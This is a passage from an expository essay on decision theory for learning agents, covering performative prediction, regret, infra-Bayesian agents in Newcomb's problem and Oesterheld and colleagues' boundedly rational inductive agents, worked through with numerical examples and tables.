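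Sometimes the mixture is optimal as well. In one of their examples, a model is a number θ between 0 and 1, its loss is its squared distance from the outcome, and the outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If a developer retrains on only the latest outcome, the model alternates between 0 and 1 and has the highest possible loss every time. Retraining on all outcomes so far has low regret, and its models approach 1/2, which has the lowest loss. But the same procedure does badly in the earlier example where the only stable model has the highest loss, because it drifts towards that model, though more slowly than retraining on the latest data would.

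In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) instead measure a developer's losses against those of the optimal model, which is the counterpart of policy regret. They point out that methods which converge to stable models don't in general keep this regret low. Finding the optimal model requires deploying some models, since it is hard to know how a traffic forecast will change traffic before anyone uses it.

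The rewards of untaken actions are useful here as evidence rather than as a benchmark. Once a model is in use, its developer can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data. If the data can shift only a little, a model that scores badly on the present data can't do well after deployment. Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm uses this reasoning to discard whole groups of poor models without deploying any of them.

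Suppose a fleet of careful cars scores 70 points out of 100, and occasional aggressive trips score 60. If other drivers' reactions can never shift either score by more than 2 points, an always aggressive fleet would score at most 62, so the manufacturer doesn't need to try one. In the appendix's problem, the rewards can shift by as much as 3/4. An agent at p = 0 sees a reward of 1/4 for both actions, but for all it knows, always taking a1 could give any reward up to 1, so it has to experiment.

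An agent may not have to try every policy. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data depend on the model and then calculating which model would be best if that estimate were right. An agent that knows the payoffs are straight-line functions of p could estimate them by spending some time at p = 1/4 and some at p = 3/4.

| p | D(a1) | D(a2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, measured | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
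| 3/4, measured | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| 1, extrapolated | 0.75 | 1 |

From these lines the agent can calculate V(p) for every p and choose p = 1, a policy it has never followed. It can avoid trying every policy only by assuming that the lines are straight. If the predictor punished any agent with p above 0.9, the measurements would not show it.

### An agent that already knows the predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses Newcomb's problem to test an agent that ranks whole policies. The agent is based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that have no good grounds for assigning probabilities to the environments they might be in. It keeps a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across that set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe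 their agent as the first working version for simple problems.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. One can picture him as reading the agent's probability p of one-boxing with probability 2α − 1 and guessing at random otherwise, so he predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

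V(p) = (11 − 10α) + (20α − 11)p

The coefficient of p is zero at α = 0.55. Always taking one box is the best policy above this accuracy, and always taking two boxes is the best policy below it.

| Predictor's accuracy α | Always one box | Always two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and received the corresponding reward, both above and below the break-even accuracy. An agent that minimised regret in the sense used so far would take both boxes at every accuracy, because two-boxing always yields 1 more and the regret is p. Aryal and colleagues instead use "regret" for the shortfall from the optimal policy.

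The experiment confirms that an agent which ranks policies by expected reward will one-box when it should, but it doesn't test whether the agent could have discovered that it should. The program contained the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, "there is nothing to be learned". The worst-case rule had no effect either, since the agent knew which environment it was in. Any program that calculated V(p) for a list of policies and picked the policy with the largest value would have got the same results.

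The worst-case rule did matter in another experiment, an ordinary bandit problem where the better of two options carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some environments. When 99% of the environments had this risk but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed only 1% did, the Bayesian's median regret was about 610 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was about 10. When only 1% had the risk and the Bayesian knew this, its median regret was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian's was about 40. This kind of caution mainly helps an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong.

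### Believing promises until they fail

Oesterheld and colleagues take the second approach. Their criterion uses only the rewards that the agent receives, so the question of what another action would have paid never comes up. The agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option and gives an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward it is about to get. It also has a set of *hypotheses*, rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. An agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two requirements:

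- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It doesn't ignore a better offer without good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it, by doing what it recommends, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

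Neither requirement achieves much alone. An agent could satisfy the first by always estimating 0 and choosing any option. Under the second, it must raise its estimate to match any promise that proves reliable, and under the first, it must then earn what it estimates.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has a budget, and in each round it bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so a few unlucky tests can't exclude it forever. The allowances paid per round shrink towards zero, which makes the agent's average overestimate shrink too.

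Their Theorem 3 concerns problems with a guaranteed reward. Suppose that in every round the agent can easily identify an option that brings at least L whenever the agent takes it. Then the agent's average reward will be at least L in the long run. The proof is short:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises L.
2. No test of it can ever fall short, so the agent may estimate less than L in only finitely many rounds.
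3. The agent doesn't overestimate, so its average reward must be at least L as well.

Suppose a deterministic agent that meets the criterion faces the appendix's problem repeatedly. Whenever it takes a1, the predictor's copy has also taken a1, so p is 1 and the reward is 3/4. The theorem applies with L = 3/4. Since the agent's reward for a2 is only 1/4, it must take a1 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

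Always choosing a1 has regret because the untaken action has a reward of 1, but that reward does not affect this result. A hypothesis may well promise 1 for a2, and the agent must then test it from time to time. But in a test round a deterministic agent is certain to take a2, so the copy takes it too and the reward is 1/4. Each test adds 3/4 to the gap between the rewards the hypothesis promised and those the agent received, and the agent can test it more and more rarely. By the same theorem, a deterministic agent chooses the safe action in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, with L = 1/2.

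The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that is. An agent could take a2 for the first million rounds and still satisfy the criterion.

### When the agent tosses a coin

The argument depends on p being 1 whenever the agent takes a1. An agent that takes a1 with probability 0.01 receives only 0.255 when it does. (From here on, we assume for simplicity that the predictor gives exactly D(a) rather than a random amount with that average.) For this agent, a hypothesis that promises 3/4 for a1 will fail every test, although an agent that followed it in every round would receive exactly 3/4.

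An agent can exploit this to satisfy the criterion while earning little. Suppose its program contains a list that marks one round in ten as a test round. The predictor's copy of the program also contains the list, but the hypotheses have no access to it and can't predict which rounds it marks.

| | Share of rounds | p | D(a1) | D(a2) | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 9/10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.3225 |
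| Test rounds | 1/10 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.2575 | 0.2575 |

The agent receives an average reward of about 0.316 and always estimates 0.30, so it doesn't overestimate. It counts a round as a test of a hypothesis only if the round is on the list. Any hypothesis that promises more than 0.30 in infinitely many rounds does so in infinitely many test rounds, and in infinitely many of those the agent happens to take the recommended action. Neither action yields more than 0.2575 in test rounds, so the reward in each of these tests is at least 0.04 less than promised. The agent therefore meets both requirements while receiving less than half the reward it could get.

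Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar construction for a different purpose. They prove that two agents of their kind can settle into almost any pattern of play in a repeated game, as long as each earns more than it could guarantee by sticking to a single action. The agents in their proof test rival hypotheses only in rounds where the other player is keeping their payoff low. The possible outcomes include cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also many less attractive ones.

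The list must be secret. If every tenth round were a test round, a hypothesis could recommend a2, promising 0.32 in the other nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The agent would have to test the hypothesis in ordinary rounds, where a2 yields 0.325, so it could no longer dismiss it.

The criterion can also reject an agent that does very well. Suppose an agent takes a1 with probability 0.99 in every round and explores otherwise. It earns about 0.747, almost the maximum. But whenever it takes a2, it receives 0.9925, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for a2 passes every test. The agent would have to raise its estimate to at least 0.9, which is more than it earns. So the criterion again depends on regret, the amount by which a2's reward exceeds the agent's own, and no agent that follows the same mixture of a1 and a2 in every round can meet it.

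The solution is to let hypotheses recommend policies and to count a round as a test only if the agent and the predictor's copy both set p to the recommended value. A test of "always a1" then happens at p = 1 and yields a reward of 3/4, as it does for a deterministic agent, and the argument of Theorem 3 holds. Batches achieved the same for Exp3.

### Must a rational agent randomise?

The two approaches have differed over randomness from the start. A deterministic agent facing the Simplified Adversarial Offer can't be Hannan consistent, so a theory that requires vanishing regret in effect requires the agent to randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues find this implausible. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on agents rarely lacking independent randomness.

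They also answer their own objection in the obvious way, since they note that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. People find it hard to behave randomly, but neither their theory nor regret minimisation applies directly to people.

This answer shows that the requirement is usually feasible, but not that it is reasonable. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, as calculated earlier, an agent that randomises until it has no regret earns no more than one that always takes the safe action, although a better mixture is available. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, an agent can meet the requirement of vanishing regret without making the best use of randomness.

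A theory can let agents randomise without requiring them to. Suppose survival in Death in Damascus is worth 1 and the agent has a third option, letting a coin that Death can't foresee choose the city. Another of Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems covers options whose rewards vary at random around an average that the agent can calculate. An agent that meets their criterion will in the long run earn at least that average, which for the coin is 1/2. It learns to toss the coin because tossing it is rewarded. Without the coin, a deterministic agent whom Death predicts perfectly dies every time under any criterion.
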